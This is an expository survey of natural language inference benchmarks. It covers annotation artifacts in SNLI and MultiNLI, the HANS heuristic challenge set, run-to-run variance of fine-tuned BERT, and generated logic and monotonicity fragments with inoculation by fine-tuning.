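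In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) used an off-the-shelf program that looks only at which words and word pairs occur. It was right on 67 percent of SNLI, twice as often as a simple guess. They called the clues it used annotation artefacts and traced them to the workers' habits. To write a true sentence quickly, a worker makes the premise vaguer, so words like "animal" and "outdoors" indicate entailment. To write a sentence that might be true, the worker adds a purpose, a cause or an adjective, so "because", "tall" and longer sentences indicate neutral. "Nobody" and "sleeping" indicate contradiction, the latter because someone who is asleep isn't doing whatever the caption describes. The instructions probably encouraged some of this, since their example of a true caption contains both "animals" and "outdoors" and their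 example of a possible one adds a purpose.

Gururangan and colleagues divided the SNLI test set into items that their program, which saw only the hypothesis, got right and items it got wrong. The best of three models that saw both sentences scored 93.4 percent on the first group and 72.7 percent on the second. The gap suggests that these models used the clues too, but it probably overstates how much, since mislabelled and unusually difficult items are also likely to end up in the second group.

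Deleting the easy items from the training data doesn't reliably fix the problem. If every contradiction containing "no" is removed, the word remains only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, and a model can learn that "no" rules out contradiction.

Generated data can have the same fault. The SPR hypotheses come from templates, such as one about whether a participant was aware of an event, and the premise-blind model outscored the best published system, which had reached 80.6 percent. The premise-blind model learned nothing useful from DPR, where each premise comes with two hypotheses that differ only in the noun that replaces a pronoun. For the premise "People raise dogs because they are obedient", one hypothesis replaces "they" with "dogs" and the other with "people". Because the paired hypotheses are so similar, few words go with only one label. But DPR has only 3,400 items, so the model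 may have had too little data to find any clues.

### Disagreement that more labels don't remove

Taking a majority vote makes sense if every pair has one right label and annotators sometimes miss it. In *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019) tested this assumption. They took 100 pairs from each of five datasets, including SNLI and MultiNLI, and asked 50 people per pair to rate how likely the hypothesis was, given the premise, on a slider from "definitely false" to "definitely true". Removing unreliable workers and unusable pairs left 496 pairs, with an average of 39 answers each.

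If people disagreed only because of random mistakes, their answers would form a single bell curve around the right one, whereas two different readings of the pair would produce two clusters. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski set aside ten answers and fitted two models to the rest, one with a single bell curve and one that could use several. They then checked which model better predicted the ten answers. For most pairs the two did equally well, but where they differed, the one that could use several curves was nearly always better. The clusters therefore reappeared in answers that weren't used to fit the model, which random mistakes would not produce. The disagreement also persisted when the researchers collected more ratings or varied the amount of context.

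Researchers began arguing about how to define the task soon after the first RTE competition. As Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recount, the linguist Annie Zaenen and colleagues wanted a stricter definition that limited the use of world knowledge and separated entailment from what a speaker merely suggests. Christopher Manning, who later helped create SNLI, replied that the task should be natural for untrained people and that programs should model the inferences people actually make. The field largely followed Manning, but if people consistently differ in the inferences they make, one gold label per pair describes those inferences poorly.

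### Testing for a suspected shortcut

A score on SNLI or MultiNLI also doesn't show which parts of language a model handles badly. *GLUE* (2018), a collection of language tasks that includes MultiNLI, came with a separate diagnostic set for this purpose. It consists of hand-picked inference pairs, each tagged with the phenomena it involves, much as FraCaS groups its problems by topic. *GLUE* recommends using the set to compare different models on the same category and warns against comparing one model's scores across categories. A low score on negation, for example, may only mean that the negation items are harder than the others. The tags can show which phenomena a model gets wrong, but not how it arrives at its wrong answers.

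To test whether a model relies on a shortcut, a researcher can guess the shortcut and write items on which it fails. One possible shortcut was already visible in SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues had found that 8.8 percent of the entailed hypotheses use only words from their premise, compared with 0.2 percent of the others. A model could do well on such pairs by answering "entailment" without working out what either sentence means.

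In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) built a challenge set called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to test whether a model has learned any of three rules of thumb. Each rule wrongly gives the answer "entailment" for the pair beside it.

| Heuristic | A premise entails every hypothesis that is … | Premise | Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | made up only of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
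| Subsequence | an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| Constituent | a complete phrase or clause of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The rules are nested, since every complete clause in the premise is an unbroken run of words, and every such run consists of words from the premise. To keep the rules distinct, McCoy and colleagues made sure that no item written for a broader rule also fit a narrower one.

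MultiNLI's training data favors these rules. The lexical overlap rule gives the right answer for 2,158 training pairs and the wrong one for only 261, so it is right 89 percent of the time when it applies. In 133 of the 261 exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning that a dropped negation means contradiction, and keep the overlap rule for everything else. The pairs to which the rule applies make up only 0.6 percent of the training set, so a model that learns a mistaken rule loses very little accuracy on that set.

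A template can generate any number of exceptions. One template pairs the premise "The N₁ P the N₂ V" with the hypothesis "The N₂ V", where N stands for a noun, P for a preposition and V for a verb. In "The lawyer by the actor ran", the lawyer ran, but "the actor" stands directly before the verb. The hypothesis "The actor ran" is therefore an unbroken run of words from the premise, yet it doesn't follow. The same holds for any nouns, preposition and verb the program inserts.

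For each heuristic, HANS has five templates of this kind and five for which the heuristic gives the right answer. One of the latter turns "The authors called the judges near the doctor" into "The authors called the judges". Each of the 30 templates supplies 1,000 items, so the set has 30,000, half of them entailments. A model that follows the heuristics will get that half right and the other half wrong.

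McCoy and colleagues also tried to rule out other explanations for failure. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order, because a model could reject "The book read the student" just for being absurd. They used only verbs that appear in the MultiNLI training data at least 50 times in each construction the template needs.

HANS uses only two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because contradiction and neutral were often hard to tell apart. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, which would make "The actor helped the judge" a contradiction, but the actor may have helped too, which would make it neutral. Some of the entailment labels can also be disputed. HANS labels "Before the actor slept, the senator ran" as entailing "The actor slept", but a "before" clause can describe something that never happened, as in "Mozart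 died before he finished his Requiem".

### High scores on one half, low scores on the other

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS. The Decomposable Attention model (DA) ignores word order, ESIM processes words in sequence, and SPINN uses a syntax tree. The fourth model, BERT, was the only one pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text.

| Model | MultiNLI | Entailment: overlap | Entailment: subsequence | Entailment: constituent | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
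|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98% | 100% | 99% | 1% | 2% | 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96% | 96% | 93% | 2% | 6% | 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95% | 99% | 98% | 16% | 4% | 16% |

BERT almost always answered "entailment" on HANS. Its average was about 55 percent, close to what guessing would give, but a guesser would be right about half the time on each label. BERT's answers are strong evidence for the overlap rule or something close to it, and this evidence depends on having entailment and non-entailment items in the same vocabulary.

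BERT's accuracy varied across the individual templates. It was right on 39 percent of items like the premise "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" with the hypothesis "The actor saw the doctor", but on none of those that swap subject and object, as in "The judge called the lawyer" and "The lawyer called the judge". When the premise contained an "if" clause, BERT was right on about half the items that used that clause as the hypothesis and on none that used the main clause, though neither clause is entailed. A model that always applied the three rules would have scored zero on all of these templates.

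People find some of the items hard too. On a sample of HANS, 95 Mechanical Turk workers averaged 76 percent, while the same population scored 92 percent on MultiNLI. McCoy and colleagues had already excluded another 105 workers for failing simple control questions. Three linguists who hadn't seen the set before averaged 97 percent. Some of the difficulty comes from sentences that mislead readers at first, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", which means that the senators who were paid in the office danced. But the workers did about equally well on entailments (75 percent) and non-entailments (77 percent), so their mistakes don't follow the same pattern as the models' mistakes.

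A model might fail because it can't represent the difference between subject and object, or because its training never required it to use that difference. To find out which, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new items from the same 30 templates to the MultiNLI training data, an increase of about 8 percent. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100 percent on every part of HANS, and their MultiNLI scores rose very slightly. DA, which doesn't represent word order, still got only 26 percent on the non-entailed overlap items, as expected. For BERT, the main problem was therefore the original training data. A similar check that adds only a small number of items is called inoculation by fine-tuning.

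High scores after such training may only show that the model has learned the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore repeated the training, leaving out six of the 30 templates at a time and testing the models on those six. BERT's accuracy rose from 0 to 100 percent on subject-object swaps that it hadn't seen in training. But when the added data contained passives only as non-entailments, its accuracy on entailed passives, such as the inference from "The authors were supported by the tourists" to "The tourists supported the authors", fell from 100 percent to 0. BERT had apparently learned a new shortcut from the added templates, which was to answer "non-entailment" to any passive premise.

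### One hundred runs of the same model

The BERT scores in the table come from a single training run. Fine-tuning starts with some randomly set parameters and shuffles the training examples, and a number called the seed determines these random choices. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*) fine-tuned BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, changing only the initial parameters of the small classifier on top of BERT and the order of the examples.

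On MultiNLI, all 100 runs scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent. Any two of them gave the same label to 93 percent of the items on average. On HANS, the results for non-entailed items were:

| Non-entailed items | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| Subject-object swap only | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| All subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| All constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

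The finding that BERT always fails on subject-object swaps was partly due to chance in a single run, since another run with the same data and the same MultiNLI score got two thirds of them right. The failure on subsequence items held across all 100 runs, none of which got more than 14 percent right.

The models from these runs all score about equally well on MultiNLI, because so few of its items distinguish the overlap rule from real attention to word order. Whether a model learns the rule or attends to word order is therefore largely a matter of chance. Researchers can't detect this from ordinary test scores, and they can detect it with a challenge set only if they train the model more than once.

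Comparing two models is harder still. On the lexical overlap items, the standard deviation between runs was 12 percentage points. If a second model varied as much and each model had a single run, a gap of 33 points or more would arise by chance about one time in twenty. With ten runs of each model, the same would be true of a gap of about 11 points between their averages. Much published work on challenge sets reports smaller differences from single runs.

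All 100 runs started from the same pretrained BERT, and McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would add more variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that two runs from the same pretrained model agreed on 88 percent of the non-entailed HANS items, compared with 82 percent for two runs whose pretraining had also used different seeds. On MultiNLI, agreement dropped less, from 94 to 90 percent.

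### Larger models

The 2019 HANS scores come from models that are now very old, and developers have mostly stopped reporting inference scores. According to *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024), GPT-3 in 2020 was the only major language model release up to 2024 to include any. The researchers tested three Llama 3.1 models and three Mistral models on HANS, SNLI, MultiNLI and two other sets. All six were base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. The researchers put the answer options in the prompt and took the most probable letter as the model's answer.

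Without worked examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on HANS, SNLI and MultiNLI. One example helped a great deal, and the gains levelled off at around ten examples. The largest models scored well above 70 percent on these sets, but no model exceeded 70 percent on Adversarial NLI, for which people had written hypotheses specifically to fool a model.

Madaan and colleagues plot only overall accuracy for HANS, not accuracy for each label. But a model that scores above 70 percent overall must score above 40 percent on the non-entailed half, even if it gets every entailment right. BERT averaged 12 percent on that half in 2019. So the larger models don't simply answer "entailment" whenever the words overlap, though the figure doesn't show how much of that habit remains. The researchers picked the worked examples at random once and kept them fixed, so these scores may also depend partly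 on a single random choice, as BERT's did.

Memorised test items don't explain the improvement. Madaan and colleagues trained two models themselves, looked for overlap between the training text and the test sets, and found almost none for HANS. If they had found some, anyone could have run the templates again with other nouns and verbs, which isn't possible with SNLI or MultiNLI.

It has become hard to tell whether a model's answer is wrong on the crowd-written sets. Madaan and colleagues read 40 MultiNLI items that the largest Llama model had labeled incorrectly, and found every one open to interpretation. In one item, the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's. The hypothesis is "I thought I would like working on Liddy's campaign the best." The gold label is neutral, but the model chose entailment. In a later study that collected 100 labels per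 item, 66 people also chose entailment and 32 chose neutral. On a strict reading, neutral is right because there may have been a third campaign. All 100 BERT runs also got this item wrong.

That later study covers about 1,500 items from SNLI and 1,500 from MultiNLI, and these items seem to be harder than average. Using the majority of each item's 100 labels as the gold label changes 25 percent of the SNLI labels and 32 percent of the MultiNLI ones. This change raises the largest Llama model's accuracy on the MultiNLI items from 64 to 70 percent.

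Models have improved greatly since then. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, scored 94 percent on a task that requires complete logical proofs, while OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 35 percent. A model that can write such proofs is unlikely to confuse "The judge called the lawyer" with "The lawyer called the judge", although a proof task is only indirect evidence about HANS. *Stress-Testing* also distinguishes tests on which only the best few models score about 95 percent from tests on which most models score above 90. The first kind can still separate weaker models from stronger ones, as HANS and MultiNLI did for the Llama models in 2024.

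## Eight generated fragments for logic and monotonicity

*Probing Natural Language Inference Models through Semantic Fragments* (Richardson, Hu and colleagues, 2019) starts from phenomena that logicians had already described exactly, such as conditionals, whereas HANS, from the same year, starts from McCoy and colleagues' guess about how models go wrong. Richardson, Hu and colleagues wrote sentence forms and rules for each phenomenon and had a program generate labelled pairs from them. They then asked three questions about every fragment. Can a model learn it from scratch, with no other training in inference? How well does a model do if it has already trained on SNLI and MultiNLI? If it does badly, can a little more training fix that without making it worse at what it could do before?

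The third question was unusual because most challenge sets of the time only exposed a weakness. Richardson and colleagues pointed out that people can keep inventing fragments indefinitely, and that it is impractical to retrain a model on more than 900,000 ordinary pairs for each new fragment, so they wanted a repair that takes minutes.

They built eight fragments. Six test elementary logic and two test monotonicity.

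### Who visited where

The logic fragments grew out of templates in *A logical-based corpus for cross-lingual evaluation* (Salvatore, Finger and Hirata, 2019). The templates describe a small world in which people can visit places or each other, and one person can be taller than another or the same height. Salvatore and colleagues first wrote each inference pattern in a formal notation and then replaced the symbols with names and words, so they could produce the same test in English and Portuguese. The English training items use men's names and countries, while the test items use women's names and American cities, so memorising facts about the people and countries in the training items doesn't help on the test.

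Their items had two labels, contradiction and everything else. A typical premise listed some visits, as in "Charles has visited Chile, Joe has visited Japan", and the hypothesis denied a visit. It contradicted the premise if the visit was on the list. Richardson and colleagues needed a third label, but a list of visits never entails that somebody did not go somewhere. They solved this by adding "only" to the premise. From "Dave has only visited Israel", the program can produce a hypothesis for each label:

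| What the hypothesis denies | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| the visit in the premise | Dave didn't visit Israel. | contradiction |
| a visit by the same person to another place | Dave didn't visit Russia. | entailment |
| a visit by another person | Bill didn't visit Israel. | neutral |

All three hypotheses have the same form, so a model has to compare their names with those in the premise. When the premise is this short, that comparison is enough to determine the label. The label is neutral if the person doesn't appear in the premise, entailment if the person does but the place doesn't, and contradiction if both do.

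This trick fails on longer premises. If Laurie has only visited Nephi and Marion has only visited Calistoga, then Laurie didn't visit Calistoga, although both names occur in the premise. Richardson and colleagues use this pair as their example of the negation fragment, but they label it a contradiction, which conflicts with their own template. The error may be only in the article, but if it is also in the data, correct answers to such examples are marked wrong.

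The other five logic fragments look like this, with some premises shortened:

| Fragment | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | Travis, Arthur, Henry and Dan have only visited Georgia. | Dan didn't visit Rwanda. | entailment |
| Quantifier | Everyone has visited every place. | Virgil didn't visit Barry. | neutral |
| Counting | Nellie has visited Carrie, Billie, John and eight other people. | Nellie has visited more than 10 people. | entailment |
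| Conditional | Dave visited Israel and if Dave visited Israel then Bill visited Russia. | Bill visited Russia. | entailment |
| Comparative | John is taller than Gordon and Erik. | Erik is taller than Gordon. | neutral |

The quantifier example is neutral because Barry is a person and the premise is only about places. The name is a model's only evidence that Barry is a person, and some names, like Georgia, could refer to a person or a place.

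Another quantifier premise is "Someone visited every person". Richardson and colleagues give it the formula ∃x ∀y visited(x, y), meaning that a single person visited everybody. Like Montague's "Every man loves a woman", the sentence has a second reading, ∀y ∃x visited(x, y), on which everybody had a visitor but not necessarily the same one. Both readings entail their hypothesis "A person visited Mark". But a hypothesis such as "Nobody visited both Mark and Tim" would contradict the first reading and be neutral on the second, so a model that uses the second reading would get that item wrong even though its logic was sound.

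Each logic fragment has 5,000 pairs. Richardson and colleagues used 3,000 for training, 1,000 for choosing settings and 1,000 for the final test, which uses names that never occur in training. They could have generated more pairs, but they wanted to see how little data a model needs.

### An arrow on every word

The monotonicity fragments extend FraCaS's test of whether a sentence stays true when a more general or more specific term replaces one of its words. FraCaS covered sixteen determiners, testing one position at a time in simple sentences. To generate items automatically, a program has to compute the answer for every word, including words deep inside a relative clause.

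Logicians have a method for this, the monotonicity calculus, which Johan van Benthem proposed in 1986 and Víctor Sánchez-Valencia worked out in 1991. It marks each word with an arrow. An upward arrow (↑) means that a more general word can replace this one without loss of truth, a downward arrow (↓) means that a more specific word can, and an equals sign means that neither replacement is safe. Icard and Moss (2014), in *Recent Progress on Monotonicity*, list the effect of each quantifier on its noun and on the verb phrase:

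| Quantifier | Noun | Verb phrase |
|---|---|---|
| every | ↓ | ↑ |
| some, at least n | ↑ | ↑ |
| no, at most n | ↓ | ↓ |
| most | = | ↑ |
| exactly n | = | = |

The program first gives the whole sentence an upward arrow and then works down through its phrases. A phrase takes the arrow of the larger phrase that contains it unless it is in a position marked ↓, which flips the arrow. Everything inside a position marked = gets an equals sign.

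In "No dog who touched every cat danced", the word "no" turns the arrows in "dog who touched every cat" downward. "Every" then flips the arrow on "cat" again, so it points up. The sentence should therefore entail "No dog who touched every animal danced", and it does, because a dog that touched every animal also touched every cat and so can't have danced.

Richardson and colleagues generated their premises with a small grammar and 119 words, mostly for animals, objects and simple actions. A noun phrase has a determiner, an optional adjective and a noun, sometimes followed by a clause such as "who danced" or a phrase such as "without strong smell". Clauses can nest because they can contain other noun phrases. They call the grammar regular, meaning that a program with a fixed amount of memory could check its sentences word by word. This is true only because they limit the number of relative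 clauses, since clauses like "who the cat saw" could otherwise nest to any depth.

They made two versions from the same vocabulary. In the simple version, a sentence has at most one relative clause, and the program draws on five quantifiers. In the hard version, a sentence can have up to three relative clauses, and the program draws on 14 quantifiers and makes more substitutions. The two versions have 10,000 pairs in total.

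### From arrows to labels

The program also needs to know which words are more general than others. Richardson and colleagues wrote an ordering by hand, in which poodle ≤ dog ≤ mammal ≤ animal means that every poodle is a dog, and so on. Verbs have an order too (waltz ≤ dance ≤ move), and so do quantifiers (every ≤ most ≤ some). To turn a premise into pairs, the program follows an algorithm that Hu, Chen and Moss, in *Natural Language Inference with Monotonicity*, had first written to solve FraCaS problems. For the premise "All dogs danced", the arrows are all↑ dogs↓ danced↑, and the program can produce these hypotheses:

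| Replacement | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| dogs → poodles (with the arrow) | All poodles danced. | entailment |
| danced → moved (with the arrow) | All dogs moved. | entailment |
| all → some (with the arrow) | Some dogs danced. | entailment |
| dogs → mammals (against the arrow) | All mammals danced. | neutral |
| danced → waltzed (against the arrow) | All dogs waltzed. | neutral |
| all → no (a separate rule) | No dogs danced. | contradiction |

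The program then repeats the process on the entailed sentences to get longer chains. Entailment labels remain correct, since whatever follows from "All poodles danced" also follows from "All dogs danced". Contradiction labels remain correct too, but neutral labels can become wrong. Going against the arrow in "All poodles danced" can turn "poodles" back into "dogs", which gives the original premise, and a sentence is never neutral towards itself. The program has to discard such candidates. The pseudocode published by Richardson and colleagues does not include this step, although their actual program may.

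Because the grammar and lexicon are closed, Richardson and colleagues can prove that every arrow is correct. This would be hard to do for ordinary text. In *Can neural networks understand monotonicity reasoning?*, Yanaka, Mineshima and colleagues (2019) compiled MED, a set of 5,382 monotonicity problems, without such a grammar. *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?* (2026) presents a rule-based program that marks arrows. After two revisions against MED, the program still agreed with it on only 88.3 percent of the items.

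Correct arrows don't guarantee correct labels, because the labels also depend on how the designers ordered the words by meaning. Their ordering lists steel as a kind of iron and treats "slept" and "moved" as incompatible, although people can move while asleep. The step from "all" to "some" is a larger problem. Under the usual formula for "every", a sentence about "all dogs" doesn't imply the same sentence about "some dogs" if there are no dogs. Hu and colleagues discuss this problem for "all" and "no". They concede that a sentence with "all" doesn't strictly contradict its counterpart with "no", but they choose what they regard as the more natural meaning of "all", in which a speaker who says "all animals" takes for granted that animals exist.

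Even this natural meaning does not justify every label. As an example of entailment, Richardson and colleagues give the premise "All black mammals saw exactly 5 stallions who danced" and the hypothesis "A brown or black poodle saw exactly 5 stallions who danced". The program derives the hypothesis in three steps, replacing "all black mammals" with "all black poodles", then with "a black poodle", and finally with "a brown or black poodle". The second step requires that a black poodle exists. The premise presupposes that there are black mammals, but they could all be horses, in which case the premise could be true and the hypothesis false. The label is right only if there is at least one animal of every kind mentioned in these steps.

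### Inoculation

McCoy and colleagues added new items to BERT's training data and traced its failures on HANS mainly to that data. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, proposed a similar check that needs far fewer examples. They fine-tune a model on a small sample from the challenge set, then retest it on both the challenge set and the original test set. If it does well on both, the original training data had a gap. If neither score changes, the model itself probably can't handle the task. If its score on the original test falls, the two datasets conflict in some way, for example because each has its own artefacts.

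They saw all three outcomes on a group of MultiNLI challenge sets. In one set, every hypothesis ended in the meaningless addition "and true is true", which lowered the scores of ESIM and DA, two of the models from the HANS experiments. After training on 100 examples, ESIM had closed over 90 percent of the gap. On a set with spelling mistakes, extra training made little difference. On a set about numbers, ESIM needed only 100 examples to close the gap but lost accuracy on MultiNLI.

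That last result looked suspiciously good, since a model is unlikely to learn arithmetic from 100 sentences. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules could solve more than 80 percent of the number set. For instance, 35 percent of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those were labeled neutral. A model's improvement on a challenge set may therefore only show that the set was easy to exploit.

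Richardson and colleagues changed the method so that it looks for a model that does well on both tests. They call their variant lossless inoculation. For a given number of fragment examples, between 50 and 3,000, they fine-tune J versions of the model with different settings, such as the size of each training step. They then keep the version M* with the best average score:

M* = argmax over M in {M₁, …, M_J} of ½ [S_frag(M) + S_orig(M)]

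Here S_frag is the score on the fragment, S_orig is the score on the original task, and "argmax" means the version with the highest average. Despite the name "lossless", the formula can select a version whose score on the original task has fallen. For a model that started at 85 on the original task, a version that scores 100 on the fragment and 70 on the original task averages 85, so it beats one that scores 80 and 85. Richardson and colleagues mention a stricter alternative that maximises the fragment score among versions whose original score has hardly fallen.

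The settings they varied for BERT included the random seed. The HANS experiments showed how much BERT's behaviour can differ from one seed to the next. Because they kept the best version, the results show what BERT can learn from a fragment when someone searches for a good run, and are weaker evidence of how a typical run would do.

### Before and after

Models trained only on a single fragment nearly always learned it, though counting was the hardest. But they scored below chance on ordinary inference tests and on the hand-written GLUE diagnostic set. The diagnostic set covers many of the same logical phenomena, so learning "if" and "every" from generated sentences did not help the models with those words elsewhere.

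The next table gives the results, before and after inoculation, for models already trained on ordinary inference data. Always choosing the most common label would score about 34 percent on either group of fragments.

| Model | Logic before | Logic after | Monotonicity before | Monotonicity after | Points lost on MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.3% | 98.0% | 62.8% | 97.8% | 1.3 |
| ESIM | 44.3% | 86.4% | 62.8% | 96.5% | 5.9 |
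| DA | 42.1% | 71.7% | 48.4% | 93.5% | 6.7 |

A lack of vocabulary doesn't explain BERT's low initial scores, since the same BERT scored 95.8 percent on Breaking NLI, an earlier challenge set that tests single-word replacements. Yanaka and colleagues found a similar weakness on MED, where the best models of 2019 stayed under 55 percent and did worst in downward-monotone contexts. These scores reflect the models of that time. Of the 14 language models tested in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025), six correctly judged whether a syllogism is valid more than 95 percent of the time.

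The logic scores are averages over six fragments. Models were inoculated on each fragment separately, so the scores do not measure whether one copy of BERT could learn all six in turn. The older models had the most trouble with comparatives and lost a good deal of accuracy on MultiNLI while learning them. DA could not master comparatives because it ignores word order, and "John is taller than Gordon" has the same words as "Gordon is taller than John".

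Other researchers have had mixed results with inoculation. In *Attentive Tree-structured Network for Monotonicity Reasoning* (2021), a new model showed the same pattern as BERT. It did poorly on both monotonicity fragments at first, but after training it mastered the simple one, did well on the hard one, and kept its accuracy on MED. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a study of inference from tables, training on up to 300 altered examples improved a model's scores on altered items but lowered them on the original tests.

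### Clues left in the fragments

To check for artefacts, Richardson and colleagues trained a small network on only part of each pair:

| What the network saw | Logic | Monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| hypothesis only | 49.3% | 56.7% |
| premise only | 44.3% | 57.4% |
| both sentences | 52.0% | 59.1% |

They conclude from these scores that the fragments are not trivial, which is fair, since BERT later reached 98 percent. But a network given only half of each pair shouldn't beat 34 percent by this much, so the fragments clearly contain clues, though fewer than SNLI, where a network given only the hypothesis scored 69 percent. In the third row, adding the other sentence raised accuracy by less than three points, so nearly all of this network's accuracy came from clues available in a single sentence.

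The clues in the logic fragments probably arrived with the third label. When Salvatore and colleagues trained BERT on the hypotheses or premises of their two-label version, it did no better than chance. The conditional templates, which Richardson and colleagues wrote themselves, show how a clue can get in. They published these three in simplified form, writing p for "Dave visited Israel" and q for "Bill visited Russia":

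| Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|
| p, and if p then q | q | entailment |
| p, and if p then q | not q | contradiction |
| not p, and if p then q | q or not q | neutral |

Only neutral items have "didn't" in the premise. The other items are contradictions if the hypothesis contains "didn't" and entailments if it doesn't. A program that looks only for this word would label every item from these templates correctly without using the meaning of "if". If the three labels are equally common and half of the neutral hypotheses are negative, it would label two thirds of the items correctly from the hypothesis alone. The full set of rules may contain other patterns that prevent this shortcut. A designer could also prevent it by adding neutral items with a premise such as "q, and if p then q", which contains no negation and doesn't settle whether p is true.

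In the monotonicity fragments, the premise alone partly predicts the label, so the program must not have used every premise equally often with each label. One likely cause is "exactly n", which marks the words around it with an equals sign. Substituting those words yields few entailed or neutral hypotheses, so contradictions make up a larger share of the hypotheses for these premises.

DA's result is harder to reconcile with the purpose of these fragments. After inoculation, it scored 93.5 percent on monotonicity without using word order. Yet whether "poodle" can replace "dog" depends on where "dog" appears in the sentence. "Every dog saw some cat" entails "Every poodle saw some cat", but "Every cat saw some dog" does not entail "Every cat saw some poodle". DA can't distinguish these two pairs because they contain the same words, so items that depend on this difference must be rare in the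 test or come with other clues.

### What a model has learned once it masters a fragment

Richardson and colleagues ask this question and leave it open. They suggest that a researcher who finds a gap in a model's abilities generate data for it and train the model a little more. This may close the gap or only teach the model the fragment, depending on how far the new ability extends beyond the fragment.

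BERT also did well on a second set of monotonicity items with new nouns and verbs throughout, which is one piece of evidence that its success goes beyond the word list. But the second set used the same grammar and quantifiers, and no combinations of quantifiers were held back from training.

Salvatore and colleagues found contrary evidence when they took a version of BERT pretrained on Chinese text and fine-tuned it on the Portuguese items. Its tokenizer splits Portuguese words into small pieces, so that "Gabrielle" becomes "ga", "b", "rie" and "lle". The model still solved the tasks on negation, on "and", and on descriptions such as "the person who has visited every place". They think it learned which pieces of text recur in which places. If so, a high score on these three tasks doesn't require any knowledge of Portuguese. On a mixture of all their tasks, the same model did no better than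 chance.

Numbers are a clearer case of learning that doesn't carry over. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) generated items like "My marriage lasted more than 7 years", which entails that it lasted more than 2. After training on MultiNLI, BERT got 40 percent of such items right, and with enough extra examples it became nearly perfect. By the rules of inoculation, the original training data were at fault. Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on numbers from 60 to 79 and from 200 to 299. Even after 20,000 examples, its accuracy stayed below 70 percent. A fragment that used one range throughout would not have revealed this failure. The researchers suspect that BERT had mostly memorised which of two particular numbers is larger.

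Richardson, who worked on the fragments, later tested how models handle negation. In *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) took sentences from SNLI and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one. "The three children are not holding plants" entails that they are not holding flowers, but without "not" the entailment runs the other way. BERT, trained on SNLI, was right on 94.4 percent of the items without "not" and 2.2 percent of those with it, so it almost always answered as if "not" weren't there. Geiger and colleagues then inoculated it with negated sentences, replacing different nouns in training and in the test. It scored 90.0 percent on the negated items, and its SNLI accuracy fell by only 0.3 points. ESIM scored 96.2 percent on the negated items, but its SNLI accuracy fell from 87.9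 to 56.9 percent.

A short procedure solves all of these items. It works out which of the two nouns is more general, and reverses the answer if the sentence contains "not". To test whether BERT does something similar, Geiger and colleagues ran it on one item and replaced part of its internal state with the corresponding part from another item. If that part stores which noun is more general, BERT's answer should flip whenever the two items differ in this respect, and stay the same otherwise.

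Geiger and colleagues made about seven million such swaps at one place in the network, one for every pair of items. Within four groups of 98, 63, 47 and 37 items, BERT responded to every swap as the procedure predicts. Chance would almost never produce a group larger than 20. But even the largest group is under 4 percent of the 2,678 items and includes only 13 of the 69 more specific nouns in the data. They conclude that BERT follows the procedure at least in part. They searched only one place in the network thoroughly and did not look for the largest possible group, so BERT may follow the procedure more widely.

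Two later attempts to read monotonicity from the internal states of language models reached different conclusions. *Probing Linguistic Information For Logical Inference In Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) trained small classifiers to predict the arrows in a sentence from these states, and the classifiers did badly. *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing* (2021) found that the states do record whether a position is downward. This paper studied words such as "any" and "ever", which sound natural mainly in downward positions, so a model can learn the distinction from ordinary text without drawing any inferences.

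## Nested quantifiers and what makes a test fair

A model may fail on held-out items because it generalises badly or because its training data did not determine the right answer. When BERT trained on comparisons between numbers from 30 to 49 and then failed on numbers from 200 to 299, one could have argued that nothing in the training examples showed how the larger numbers are ordered. A group at Stanford University proposed a condition for settling such disputes and applied it to sentences with two quantifiers, such as "Every baker eats some bread".

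### A fragment with two quantifiers

Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2018), in *Stress-Testing Neural Models of Natural Language Inference with Multiply-Quantified Sentences*, generate every sentence from one pattern with nine slots:

quantifier, (adjective), noun, (does not), (adverb), verb, quantifier, (adjective), noun

The slots in brackets are optional. The quantifiers are "every", "not every", "some" and "no", and each slot for a noun, verb, adjective or adverb has 100 possible words. Together, these choices give about 33 trillion sentences. The order of the quantifiers determines the reading, so "Every baker eats some bread" never means that all the bakers share one loaf.

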